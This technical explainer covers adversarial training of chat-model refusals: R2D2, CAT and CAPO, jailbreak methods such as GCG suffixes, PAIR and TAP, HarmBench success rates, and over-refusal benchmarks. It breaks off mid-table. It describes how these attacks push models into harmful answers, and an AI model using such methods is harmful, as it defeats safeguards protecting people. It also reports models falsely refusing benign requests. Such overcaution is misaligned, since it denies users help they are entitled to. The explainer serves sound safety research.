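# Adversarial training of language model refusals and its cost in false refusals

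## What is adversarial training of refusals, and how are its gains and costs measured?

Adversarial training of refusals is a way of fine-tuning chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers want these models to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with making a weapon, but people have found many ways to alter a request so that the model complies. In adversarial training, the developer simulates such an attacker during training and trains the model to refuse the altered requests. This may make the model harder to trick, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests, which an evaluation that tests only attacks will not detect.

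### How a chat model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues text but has no settled habit of refusing. Developers then train it to refuse, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual fine-tuning data as a mix of ordinary instructions with answers and harmful prompts with refusals. Citing earlier work, they say that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Here, "refusal training" means this kind of fine-tuning, with no attacker involved.

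A model that refuses harmful requests can make two kinds of error. One is answering a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak. The other is declining a harmless request, which is called a false refusal or over-refusal. False refusals happen most with benign look-alike prompts, which share words or form with harmful ones. A common example is "How to kill a Python process".

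Refusal training without an attacker already increases both correct and false refusals. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusal pairs. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and more than 20% of benign look-alikes. In their account, a training step on one prompt also shifts the model's response to other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar the prompts' gradients are (the directions in which training moves the model's parameters). The gradients of harmful prompts and their look-alikes stayed very similar throughout fine-tuning, so the model learned to refuse look-alikes too. Some of an adversarially trained model's false refusals would therefore probably occur even if it had been trained without an attacker.

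### The training objective

The objective comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input from the data 𝒟, and y is its correct output. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and δ is a change to the input that the attacker picks from an allowed set S. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the trainer attacks the current model on a batch of examples, takes an ordinary training step on the attacked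 versions, and repeats.

This objective is attractive because a small loss at the inner maximum guarantees that no change in S can fool the model. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it holds only if the attacker found the worst case. For images, Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that their attack did. They restarted the gradient-based attack 100,000 times on single examples, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss.

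The set S is much harder to define for text than for images. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a chatbot user can type almost any sequence of them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing robustness, points out that text has no natural counterpart to the small neighbourhood around an image. S could be defined as every string of a fixed length that fits after the request, but the number of such strings grows exponentially with the length. R2D2, the first method covered below, searches that set anyway, which takes a lot of computation. Later methods instead let the attacker slightly change the model's internal numbers, where gradients make the search fast.

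The attacker's aim also changes. A wrong label of any kind will do for an attack on an image classifier, whereas a jailbreaker wants one particular harmful answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write this targeted form in two steps. The attacker first solves

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in T(x)} \big[-\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

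where ŷ is the harmful answer, T(x) the set of allowed changes to the prompt x, and f the probability the model gives to an answer. The trainer then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

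The toward loss makes a refusal y more likely on the attacked prompt, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility loss keeps normal helpful answers likely on a separate set of benign conversations, 𝒟ᵤ, with no attacker. With δ set to zero, the toward and away losses become refusal training. Training with these losses is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker makes the harmful answer likely instead of maximising the trainer's loss.

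With the away loss above, the optimiser can keep pushing the harmful answer's probability down indefinitely, so Xhonneux and colleagues add a cut-off. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the source of these three losses, instead uses −log(1 − f(ŷ | x + δ)), which flattens out near zero once the harmful answer is improbable.

A model that replied to every message with the same refusal would do perfectly on the toward and away losses. Only the utility loss discourages this, and mainly on prompts like those in the benign dataset 𝒟ᵤ. If 𝒟ᵤ contains few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, nothing in the objective directly discourages refusing them.

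*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the penalty for false refusals into the training game. One model plays both attacker and defender for opposing rewards, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. The attacker gets harmless material to disguise because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything. The paper's safety theorem assumes that the defender can always earn a reward of zero with a bare refusal, so at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its play, the defender never scores below zero. The theorem does not guarantee helpful answers.

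### What the attacker may see and change

Jailbreaks come in many varieties. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) divides them into token-level attacks, which search for strings, and prompt-level attacks, which work on the wording. For judging a defence it helps to sort them by the attacker's access:

| Family | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes |
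|---|---|---|
| Gradient-searched suffixes (GCG) | the model's weights and gradients | a string of tokens after the request |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR, TAP) | the model's replies | the wording of the prompt |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | the probabilities of possible answers | a population of candidate prompts |
| Multi-turn conversation | the replies so far | the course of the conversation |
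| Perturbation of internal states | the weights and every internal value | numbers inside the model, with the text left alone |

Most real attackers can't perturb a model's internal states because customers of a hosted chatbot can send only text, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. In adversarial training, these perturbations serve mainly as a fast way to generate attacks for the model to train against.

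The meaning of a success rate also depends on how the attack relates to the defence. If a model was trained against GCG, a low success rate for GCG mostly shows that the training achieved its objective. Attacks left out of training test whether the robustness extends further. Mazeika and colleagues noted from the outset that R2D2, which was trained against GCG, improved less against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR and TAP. An adaptive attack is a harder test still, because someone designs or tunes it against the particular defended model. A defence tested only against off-the-shelf attacks may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

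### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The usual measure of the gain is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a harmful behaviour y, an attack g and a model f, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts the attack produces, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer cut off at T tokens, and c is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With one prompt per behaviour, the average over behaviours is the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. The at-least-one ASR takes a set of attacks and counts a request as broken if any of them succeeds. That is closer to the position of a real attacker, who needs only one method to work.

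The harmful requests come from HarmBench, which contains 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. The HarmBench team wrote them by hand, guided by the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. The official split puts 100 behaviours in a validation set and 410 in a test set, on which nobody may tune an attack or a defence. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model scores most answers, and a separate matching program checks for copyrighted text. An attack counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if the code it wrote would not run. This rule suits the study of refusals because it separates whether a model complies from how well it does the task, but it makes ASR a poor guide to how much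 damage an answer could do.

Implementation details change ASR a lot. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could change ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. AdversariaLLM reports that correcting errors in how attack code converts text to tokens gave up to 28% higher ASR from the same attack on the same model weights. I would not read much into a gap of a few points between two papers that used different code.

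### What a judge can get wrong

A judge model can label a harmless answer harmful, which inflates the attack success rate, or miss a harmful one, which makes a defence look better than it is. Mazeika and colleagues found that many judges from earlier work did badly on difficult cases, including answers that open with a refusal and then comply, random benign paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request.

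More recent evidence is less favorable to the judges, including HarmBench's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under attack, and reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their errors inflate the attack success rate (ASR) most for attacks that sample many answers, because each extra answer is another chance for a judge to flag a harmless one. The paper recommends multiplying ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. At a precision of 0.7, a reported ASR of 60% becomes 42%.

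The "coin flip" figure probably understates how accurate judges are on a typical evaluation. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of the output and are easy to classify. The variation in accuracy from model to model is more worrying for adversarial training, because the training changes how a model writes. If the judge errs more often on the new style than on the old, part of the measured change in ASR comes from judge error.

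### XSTest and OR-Bench

HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so it cannot be used to measure false refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a handwritten test for this purpose. Its 250 safe questions resemble unsafe ones in ten different ways, with 25 questions for each. Some use words that also have a violent meaning, while others ask about definitions, historical events, violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, mostly small edits of the safe ones, to identify models that answer everything.

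Three annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model declines and then helps anyway or mixes the two. By their count, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) fully or partially refused 59.6% of the safe questions. Automated scoring gave lower figures, with 48.4% from matching stock refusal phrases and 36.0% from using GPT-4 as a judge. Phrase matching missed some refusals and wrongly counted other responses as refusals, including GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster. All three methods ranked the models in the same order. Removing Llama 2's system prompt, without retraining, cut full refusals from 38% to 14%, so a comparison before and after training has to hold the system prompt fixed.

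Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to what they call lexical overfitting, in which a model relies on alarming words and gives too little weight to the sentence's meaning. They also note that the test's questions are short, standalone, and in English, and that a good score shows little more than that a model avoids these particular failures.

By 2024 newer models answered nearly all of the XSTest questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five that should be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, which produced 80,000 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and a set of 600 toxic prompts serves as a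 control. Responses are scored by phrase matching on the full set and by GPT-4 on the hard and toxic sets.

The hard subset consists of prompts picked because several models refused them, so Llama 3 8B's 69.3% refusal rate on it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. The rate is useful mainly for comparison with another model on the same prompts. The voting models had also passed 16% of the toxic prompts in a sample labelled by experts. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the published prompts are toxic as a result, but the share is probably higher in the hard subset, so some of the refusals there may be correct.

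Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The correlation compares different companies' models on plain requests, not one model before and after adversarial training, so it does not show that robustness must increase false refusals. A few of the models also did well on both kinds of prompt.

### Why MMLU and MT-Bench are not enough

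Papers on adversarial training often cite two general benchmarks as evidence that a model remained useful. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and MT-Bench uses a judge model to grade answers to open-ended questions. Both can detect a loss of knowledge or fluency, but neither was designed to include prompts near the border between harmless and harmful. Cui and colleagues note that random prompts from standard datasets draw very few refusals. A model could therefore keep its scores on both benchmarks while refusing a large share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Differences in prompt format can also hide refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier work ran safety tests with the model's chat template, the markers that frame a user's message, but ran utility tests without it.

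### Against what should one compare?

The undefended baseline is the same model before adversarial training. Comparing the two models shows the total change, but this combines the effect of the simulated attacker with the effect of extra refusal examples. Separating the two effects requires a third model, trained on refusal examples without the simulated attacker.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compare Llama 3 8B at baseline, after refusal training, and after adversarial training on its internal states. The GCG attack succeeded on 19.7% of requests against the baseline, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after adversarial training, so most of the improvement came from training without an attacker. The PAIR attack succeeded on 8.9% of requests against the baseline, 14.3% after refusal training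 and 3.3% after adversarial training, so only training with an attacker improved on the baseline. These figures may be too high, because the researchers estimate from reading outputs that in some cases most of the judged successes were false alarms.

Suppose we test the three versions of a model on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. We try each harmful request twice, once with a suffix attack and once with a rewriting attack.

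| | Undefended baseline | Refusal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack succeeds | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Rewriting attack succeeds | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Both succeed on the same request | 35 | 20 | 2 |
| At least one succeeds | 75 | 50 | 28 |
| Benign look-alikes refused | 8 | 17 | 23 |

The at-least-one row is the sum of the two attacks' success rates minus their overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice. This gives 60 + 50 − 35 = 75% for the baseline and 5 + 25 − 2 = 28% after adversarial training. If the training used the suffix attack and a paper reported only that attack, ASR would fall from 60% to 5% and the defence would look nearly complete, but someone who tried both attacks would still get a harmful answer to 28% of the requests.

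False refusals rise from 8% to 23%. Refusal training alone accounts for 9 of those 15 percentage points, and the simulated attacker accounts for the other 6. The simulated attacker also lowers the at-least-one ASR further, from 50% to 28%. Whether that reduction justifies the 6-point rise in false refusals depends on who uses the model and for what.

With 100 prompts, the 15-point rise has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. Xhonneux and colleagues' own refusal test has 40 harmless queries. With that many prompts, the standard error would be about 8 points, and a 15-point rise would be hard to tell from noise.

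## How does R2D2 train against searched suffixes?

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is the adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues published alongside HarmBench in February 2024. It trains the model against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. That search is very slow, and most of R2D2's design is meant to make it practical during training.

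### Why not train on a fixed set of attacks?

GCG needs a target string, the opening words of an answer that agrees to the harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to guess which changes to the suffix would make that opening more likely, tests a few hundred of them, and repeats. Formally, it tries to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

where x is the request with its suffix, t is the target string and f is the probability the model gives to t. Mazeika and colleagues report that producing a single test case this way takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary adversarial training would need fresh attacks for every batch.

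A simpler approach is to generate the attacks once and train on them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. According to Mazeika and colleagues, they trained on a fixed dataset of harmful prompts, with no attacker searching against the model as it changed, and the results were negative. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn to refuse the particular strings in the dataset, and an attacker with access to the new weights can look for others. In terms of the min-max objective, the trainer solves the outer problem using an outdated solution to the inner one. Mazeika and colleagues also mention a concurrent method by Ge and colleagues that generates new test cases during training, but only four times.

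Jain and colleagues had more success with a filter, an alternative to adversarial training that takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. The filter flags prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. GCG suffixes usually fit this description because they look like gibberish. The filter caught every prompt that the optimiser produced and let through all the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, an earlier test set. But it also flagged about one in ten benign prompts on average, and Jain and colleagues call filtering by perplexity alone heavy-handed.

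### The training loop

R2D2 keeps the search running during training but does only a little of it at a time. It holds a pool of test cases, each made up of a prompt and its target string, and carries them over from one batch to the next. Mazeika and colleagues took this idea from work on faster adversarial training for images. Each training iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a few test cases at random from the pool.
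2. Run a few GCG steps on each one against the current model, starting from wherever its last search stopped.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on the updated test cases.
4. Compute an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a batch of benign conversations.
5. Add the losses together and update the model's parameters.

At regular intervals, the trainer also resets a random share of the pool and restarts those searches. Otherwise, the pool could settle into a narrow range of suffixes.

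Reusing the test cases works because one training step changes the model only slightly. A suffix that nearly succeeded against the previous version is probably still a good starting point against the next, so a few more search steps may be enough to make it succeed.

The published settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B base, before any chat training |
| Training iterations | 500 |
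| Test cases in the pool | 180 |
| Test cases drawn per iteration | 8 |
| GCG steps on each drawn case | 5 |
| Reset | 20% of the pool every 50 iterations |
| Benign conversations | UltraChat |
| Time | 16 hours on eight A100s |

By these numbers, R2D2's attack on each test case is fairly weak. Over 500 iterations, the trainer makes 4,000 draws from a pool of 180 cases, or about 22 draws per case. At five GCG steps per draw, a case that was never reset would get about 111 steps, and most would get fewer before starting over. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full GCG attack uses hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. At roughly 500 evaluations per step, that is several hundred steps against a fixed model. R2D2 therefore falls far short of solving the inner maximum, so the min-max objective's guarantee does not apply, and only testing can show whether the resulting model resists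 a full search.

### The losses

For a test case xᵢ with target string tᵢ, the away loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

The toward loss trains the model to give one fixed refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

Mazeika and colleagues describe minimising the unweighted sum of the away loss, the toward loss and the supervised fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, which serves as the utility loss. Xhonneux and colleagues weight the away and toward losses by 0.5 and the utility loss by 1, and say they copied these weights from HarmBench.

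The away and toward losses behave quite differently once the attack starts to fail. If p is the probability of the target string, the slope of the away loss with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A target string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.01. Taken literally, the formula therefore barely penalises a model that is already close to giving the target answer. The slope of the toward loss with respect to the log-probability of the refusal is always −1, so this loss probably provides most of the training signal for most test cases.

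The toward loss matters for false refusals because it rewards only the refusal string. Suppose an attacked model gives the target string a probability of 0.1 and the refusal a probability of 0.05, and would otherwise give a harmless reply, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous. The away loss is then about 0.1 and the toward loss about 3.0, so training pushes the model almost entirely toward replacing its harmless reply with the stock refusal.

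Mazeika and colleagues say this training differs in kind from adversarial training on images. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so training on it teaches the classifier to keep its answer steady under small changes. A GCG suffix can be any string, and they describe training against it as restricting what the model can output rather than making the model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

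### How much did it cost?

Training took 128 GPU-hours, with eight GPUs running for 16 hours. A full 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 draws would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours for the searches alone. Keeping the test cases therefore cut the compute at least tenfold, although 128 GPU-hours is still a lot for 500 updates to a small model.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needed about 166 million forward and backward passes through the model, 299 times as many as one of their own methods. They assume 2,000 iterations and 32 harmful test cases per batch, while the HarmBench paper reports 500 iterations and 8 test cases. They cite the HarmBench code repository for the batch size but give no source for the number of iterations. The HarmBench paper's settings give about 10 million passes and a ratio of roughly 19.

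The published running time suggests that the lower number of iterations is right. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 batch at 1,568 seconds on a single A100. At that speed, 2,000 iterations would take about 870 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what Mazeika and colleagues report. Differences in code could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. R2D2 takes a lot of compute with either number of iterations, and the case for an attacker that needs less doesn't depend on the figure of 299.

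### Results against GCG

R2D2 resisted GCG, as it was designed to. In the main text, Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the earlier models that had best resisted this attack. The appendix's figures for R2D2 and the 7B model differ slightly, but not enough to matter. They are 5.5% and 32.5% on all the text behaviours, and 6.3% and 31.9% on the test split.

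These tests ran a new search against the finished model, so they were more demanding than the short searches used in training. Mazeika and colleagues also plotted GCG's loss during the search. The loss fell to a low value against Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base, but stayed high against the R2D2 model.

A high loss could mean that very few harmful suffixes remain, or that they exist but the gradients no longer lead the search to them. Researchers have found the second problem, called obfuscated gradients, in image models, where several defences turned out to be much weaker than they had looked. The GCG result can't distinguish between these explanations, but attacks that don't use gradients can help.

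### Results against other attacks

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because R2D2 uses Zephyr's training code. The table gives attack success rates on the HarmBench test split. "Standard" requests stand alone, while "contextual" ones refer to an accompanying passage of text. The overall figures also include requests for copyrighted text, which rarely succeed against any model.

| Attack | Zephyr, overall | R2D2, overall | R2D2, standard | R2D2, contextual |
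|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (plain request) | 67.8 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 50.6 |
| GCG | 69.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| AutoPrompt (another suffix search) | 59.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5 | 13.7 | 5.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoDAN | 75.6 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 45.7 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 32.4 | 24.8 | 20.3 | 46.0 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 63.7 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 67.9 |
| PAIR | 59.1 | 47.8 | 57.2 | 65.4 |
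| TAP | 67.8 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

Stochastic Few-Shot has another language model write new prompts, using the more promising earlier attempts as examples.

Mazeika and colleagues say that R2D2 "uniformly improves robustness across all attacks". Every attack did succeed less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. GCG's success rate fell by 63 points and TAP's by 6. With 320 text requests in the test split, the standard error on a 6-point difference is nearly 4 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the evidence for any improvement against TAP is weak. The R2D2 model refused almost all standard requests when asked plainly, but TAP still got a harmful answer 79% of the time.

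The robustness extended somewhat beyond suffixes. AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks became much less effective, even though neither closely resembles GCG. The attacks that still worked were mostly those in which another model rewrites the prompt, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of attack at once.

R2D2 resists token searches much better than other attacks, a difference that its overall average doesn't show. Across all 16 test methods in the appendix, the average attack success rate is 19.1% for R2D2, down from 62.7% for Zephyr. Seven of the methods search for tokens in much the same way as GCG, and their average success rate against R2D2 is 2.8%. The other nine, which include the plain request, average 31.7%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained against several rounds of attacks by human testers, is more vulnerable to the token searches, at 13.8%, than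 to the other methods, at 4.2%. On robustness alone, it is probably a better choice than R2D2 unless suffix attacks are the main concern. Mazeika and colleagues rank R2D2 third among all models on average success rate, behind the two smaller Llama 2 models, but their table shows that Llama 2 70B Chat also does better, at 10.6%.

### What the comparison with Zephyr leaves open

R2D2's improvement looks larger on Zephyr than it would on a model that already refuses. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, and it answered 67.8% of the harmful requests when asked plainly. GCG raised that only to 69.4%. Because there was hardly any refusal behaviour for the attack to break, much of R2D2's reduction from 69.4% to 6.3% may come from teaching the model to refuse at all. Mazeika and colleagues do not report results for refusal training without GCG, which would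 show how much of the reduction it accounts for.

Oddly, the R2D2 model gave harmful answers less often when the request had a GCG suffix. It did so for 15.0% of plain requests but only 6.3% of those with a suffix. For contextual requests, the rates were 50.6% without a suffix and 23.5% with one. One possible reason is that the training cases came from a suffix search, so the model learned to treat gibberish as a sign that it should refuse. The suffix may also just confuse the model, so that it gives a useless answer and the judge marks the attack as a failure. Either way, the low GCG figure overstates how reliably the model recognises a harmful request.

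### Was the model still useful?

Mazeika and colleagues checked general usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores models from 1 to 10. The R2D2 model scored 6.0. They compared this mainly with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 6.5, and concluded that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness "while preserving general performance".

Mistral 7B Instruct is an imperfect baseline because a different company trained it, with its own data and methods. Zephyr, which scored 7.34, is closer, but it went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Mazeika and colleagues added R2D2 to the supervised stage and left out the preference stage, so the 1.34-point gap reflects both changes. The right baseline would be Mistral 7B base after the same supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, without the away and toward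 losses. Its score could be above or below 6.5, so R2D2's effect on the MT-Bench score is unknown. The same mismatch affects the attack results, since the preference stage may have changed how readily Zephyr complies.

Mazeika and colleagues report no test of how often the R2D2 model refuses benign prompts, and the rate can't be inferred from the MT-Bench average. Suppose a refusal scores 1 and every other answer scores 6.5. A model that refused 9% of the questions would then average 6.0, but so would a model that refused none and gave slightly worse answers throughout. A reader would need the individual transcripts to tell the two cases apart.

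This omission was serious because R2D2's toward loss rewards a single stock refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues later tested the R2D2 model and found that it refused many ordinary, harmless requests.

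## How does training on perturbed embeddings and hidden states work?

R2D2 spends nearly all its compute searching for tokens. In 2024, several groups replaced that search with small changes to the numbers a model computes from the text. Some change the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each prompt token at the model's input, and others change the hidden states that later layers compute from them. Chatbot users can send only text, so these methods are useful only if a model that learns to withstand such changes also withstands text attacks that were not in its training.

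### Why is a small change to an embedding easier to find than a token?

A gradient shows how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly. In a token search, the gradient is only a rough guide, because moving slightly from one token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token. GCG must therefore test its candidates one by one. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step, so R2D2's five steps on one test case take 2,570 passes.

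An attacker who may use any vector close to the original embedding can follow the gradient directly, with no candidates to test. For a prompt of n tokens with embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ), the attacked prompt is E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, and each change must stay inside a ball of radius ε:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every token } i$$

The attacker starts from some δ and repeats the step

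$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where ŷ is the harmful answer and α is the step size. Each step moves every coordinate of every embedding a little in the direction that makes ŷ more likely, and the attacker pulls any change that leaves the ball back to its surface. One step needs one forward and one backward pass. Xhonneux and colleagues use ten steps, or 20 passes, which is 1/128 of the cost of R2D2's search on a test case.

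The limit on the size of the change is essential because without it an attacker can in effect replace the whole prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the attack's loss fell to zero on all their models, including the adversarially trained ones.

### CAT and CAPO

CAT, one of two training methods that Xhonneux and colleagues published in May 2024, combines this attack with the toward, away and utility losses. The harmful requests come from HarmBench's training data, and the refusal is always the same short sentence. The benign conversations come from UltraChat, with seven benign examples for every harmful one. To save memory, the researchers keep the model's weights at 4-bit precision and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA.

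Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's away loss and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. They don't explain why, but it may be because that loss penalises an answer very little once it is already improbable.

CAPO uses no benign data. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another by a fixed margin. The margin is measured against θ₀, a frozen copy of the model from before training:

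$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here y is the refusal and δ* is the attack. The attack is applied only to the model being trained, because attacking the frozen copy as well made training unstable.

Suppose the original model is twice as likely to give the refusal as the harmful answer when someone asks plainly. With β at 0.25, the loss is smallest when h is 2, which means multiplying that ratio by e², or about 7.4. The training target is therefore a refusal about 15 times as likely as the harmful answer, even under attack. Beyond that ratio the loss rises again, so training doesn't keep pushing the harmful answer's probability down.

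Xhonneux and colleagues say that this loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original, which is why they can leave out the benign data. The argument is weaker for benign prompts than for harmful ones, because every prompt in CAPO's loss is harmful and the loss doesn't measure changes in how the model answers other prompts. The fixed margin limits how far training has to go, but only testing the model on benign prompts can show whether it still answers them properly.

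### How much compute does this save?

The 299-fold saving that Xhonneux and colleagues report is CAPO's. By their own count of passes, CAT saves far more:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful prompts per batch | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Training iterations | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
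| R2D2's total divided by this | 1 | 708 | 299 |

CAT takes less compute than CAPO because seven-eighths of its batch is benign and needs no attack. Both ratios depend on the doubtful R2D2 settings discussed above. With the settings in the HarmBench paper, the ratio for CAT falls to about 44.

Running time may be a better guide. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per batch for both CAT and CAPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100. At that speed, full training takes about 42 minutes for CAT and 19 for CAPO, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2, so an academic group can run CAT or CAPO in an afternoon. Part of the saving must come from LoRA and the 4-bit weights rather than from the attack. The equal times per batch are also odd, since CAPO makes five times as many passes.

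Ten steps may be more than necessary. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, Xhonneux and colleagues cut CAPO's attack to a single large step. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than with ten steps, but the model also lost slightly more general ability. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step attack on hidden states takes about two-thirds of the computation in training. They generated the attacks on a pruned copy of the model and trained far fewer parameters, which cut the computation per step by 29.6% but reduced robustness by what they call a moderate amount. They worked with language models used as classifiers, so the reduction in computation may differ for chat models.

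### What did CAT and CAPO achieve?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on only the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set, because running the text attacks took a lot of compute. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows results for an attack that fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance before making the request.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Examples in the prompt |
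|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
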